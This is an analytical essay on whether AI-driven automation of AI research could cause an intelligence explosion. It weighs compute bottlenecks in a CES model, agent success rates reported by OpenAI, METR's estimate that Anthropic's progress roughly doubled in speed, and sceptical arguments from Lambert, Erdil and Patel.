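Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. When they counted a company's total research compute, labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, labour and compute appeared to be complements,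 so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Four companies are too few to tell which version is right.

The choice between these versions matters because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. *K* then grows along with *L*, and output in the CES formula has no ceiling, because doubling both inputs doubles it. This is one of Forethought's main replies to the compute objection. It works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a fixed level of ability. If useful experiments must stay close in size to the largest model the company can train, they grow with that model, and a fixed stock of chips can't run more of them.

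Forethought gives some reasons why smaller experiments could be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. But small experiments can underestimate ideas that help mainly at large scale, such as the transformer.

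Anthropic and its critics disagree about how large a productivity gain from AI it would take to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive, and said that doubling the rate of progress this way would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making research labour about five times as fast would be enough, and suggests that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would imply about eight times.

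With equal weights in the CES formula, the labour needed to double the rate of research is

*L* = (2 × 2^*ρ* − 1)^(1/*ρ*).

A fivefold increase in labour corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.35, an eightfold increase to −0.7, and a 40-fold increase to −0.96. With Anthropic's figure, even unlimited labour could only slightly more than double the rate of progress, while with Redwood Research's it could raise the rate at most about sevenfold. Different weights would change these numbers. The meaning of "productivity" also matters, since making each researcher think five times as fast is probably more useful than hiring five times as many.

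Training time could also slow the loop down. If every new model takes two months to train, there can be only six generations a year, however many AI researchers there are. Forethought replies that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain to make the model more capable. Some improvements, such as better tools, need no new training run. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided that efficiency keeps improving fast enough to allow shorter runs.

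### What the laboratories observe

AI agents do not yet do all of the research at any laboratory, but their share is growing quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, a follow-up to its September report on research agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated these success rates for tasks that researchers handed to agents:

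| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may explain only part of the increase, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. Agents also often need help with longer tasks. In its September report, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks during the previous six months.

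Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. This weakness is striking given how well agents do on kernel benchmarks. A benchmark problem has a fixed specification and an automatic test, while an engineer who changes a serving system has to make the new code work with the rest of the system.

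Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August, and some used up to $23,000. If the median kept doubling every month for another year, it would reach nearly $10 million per researcher per day, so this growth can't last long. AI use is also an input to research, not a measure of its results. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but the company also had more compute, and it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

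OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In the CES formula with equal weights, that raises the overall rate of research by only about 25–30% at a *ρ* between −1 and −0.4. The survey answers are guesses, but they suggest a far smaller gain than the 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day that OpenAI recorded in October might imply.

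Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development "led" by its Claude models, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. An AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, but it relies partly on Claude to rate them, which makes the figure less dependable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that laboratories report how they divide their compute, which would help outsiders tell whether experiments or labour are the scarcer input.

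### Has progress itself sped up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to answer this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judges that the speedup could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times.

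METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast as before. If the pace rose only 1.4 times, the lower estimate, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

Such estimates depend on where the faster trend begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows this with Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model. The index began rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed at the later Opus 4.6. The higher figure is based on a much shorter period, so a single strong model can change it a lot.

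Anthropic's public and private statements differed slightly. In August, it publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

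Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating *r* and *ρ*.

Even a reliable twofold speedup might not lead to exponential growth. If researchers became twice as productive when they started using agents, and the agents then stopped improving, the speedup would happen only once. For the loop to produce exponential or faster growth, new models would have to keep adding enough research to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. The laboratories were also adding chips throughout this period, so their results don't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

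There are some signs that agents are starting to contribute ideas. OpenAI staff said that the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

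Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical because agents are much less reliable on real work than on benchmarks. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while OpenAI's internal data gives about 12 minutes, so the benchmark figure is 133 times as high. Part of the difference comes from comparing different models, but the benchmark figure was still 33 times as high when Naam matched the models.

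This comparison doesn't contradict a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours, since an agent can succeed half the time on long tasks and still fail too often on short ones. Some of the tasks at OpenAI may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are. But unless unreliable agents can recognise their own failures, people have to keep checking their work, which limits how fast the loop can run.

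### Which assumptions are in dispute?

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that friction will slow AI's improvement of itself, partly because agents running the same model tend to have similar ideas. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could give useful work to 300 or 400 every day. These limits challenge the assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research.

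We can add this to the model by making research proportional to *S*^*λ* instead of *S*, where *λ* is below 1. Progress then accelerates only if *rλ* is above 1. For example, if doubling the number of agents raises useful research by only 50%, *λ* is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585, and *r* must be above 1.7. Historical estimates of *r* already include some of this loss because human researchers also duplicate one another's work, but copies of one model may do so more often.

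CompoundingKernel kept more than a thousand agents busy, which suggests that people don't always have to organise agents' work. But it could divide its agents among hundreds of separate kernel problems, each with a clear score. Lambert's other main argument is that the most important research lacks such scores. In his view, more than 90% of the difficulty of refining a model after pretraining lies in the last 1–3% of performance, where improving the model on one measure can easily make it worse at something else. He thinks the best researchers stand out for making many ideas work together.

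Lambert also expects people to keep control of large research budgets. Companies may let agents run small experiments freely, but they are unlikely to give them billions of dollars of compute without review. He thinks better infrastructure raises the rate of experiments by a fixed amount, much as better utilisation does in the model. He expected 2026 to bring a big step forward, so METR's finding of a twofold speedup doesn't refute his view. Several further speedups in a row would be evidence against it, especially on research without a clear score.

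Ege Erdil is more doubtful that labour can replace compute. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that progress in algorithms depends on growing compute for experiments, which makes an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips unlikely. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. In the CES formula, this view fits a clearly negative *ρ* and experiments that must grow along with the largest models. There could still be a lot of progress, but its pace would depend on how quickly companies can build and pay for more chips.

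Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One main reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that AI can produce original ideas, which many sceptics had doubted, but weaker evidence about how fast those ideas would improve AI. A computer can check a formal proof without running any training experiments, so in mathematics more inference can lead directly to more results. An AI researcher with an equally good idea for training a model still has to test it on GPUs, possibly at a large scale. Patel could therefore be right that AI will soon match the best researchers, even if Erdil is also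 right that a shortage of experiments will hold them back.
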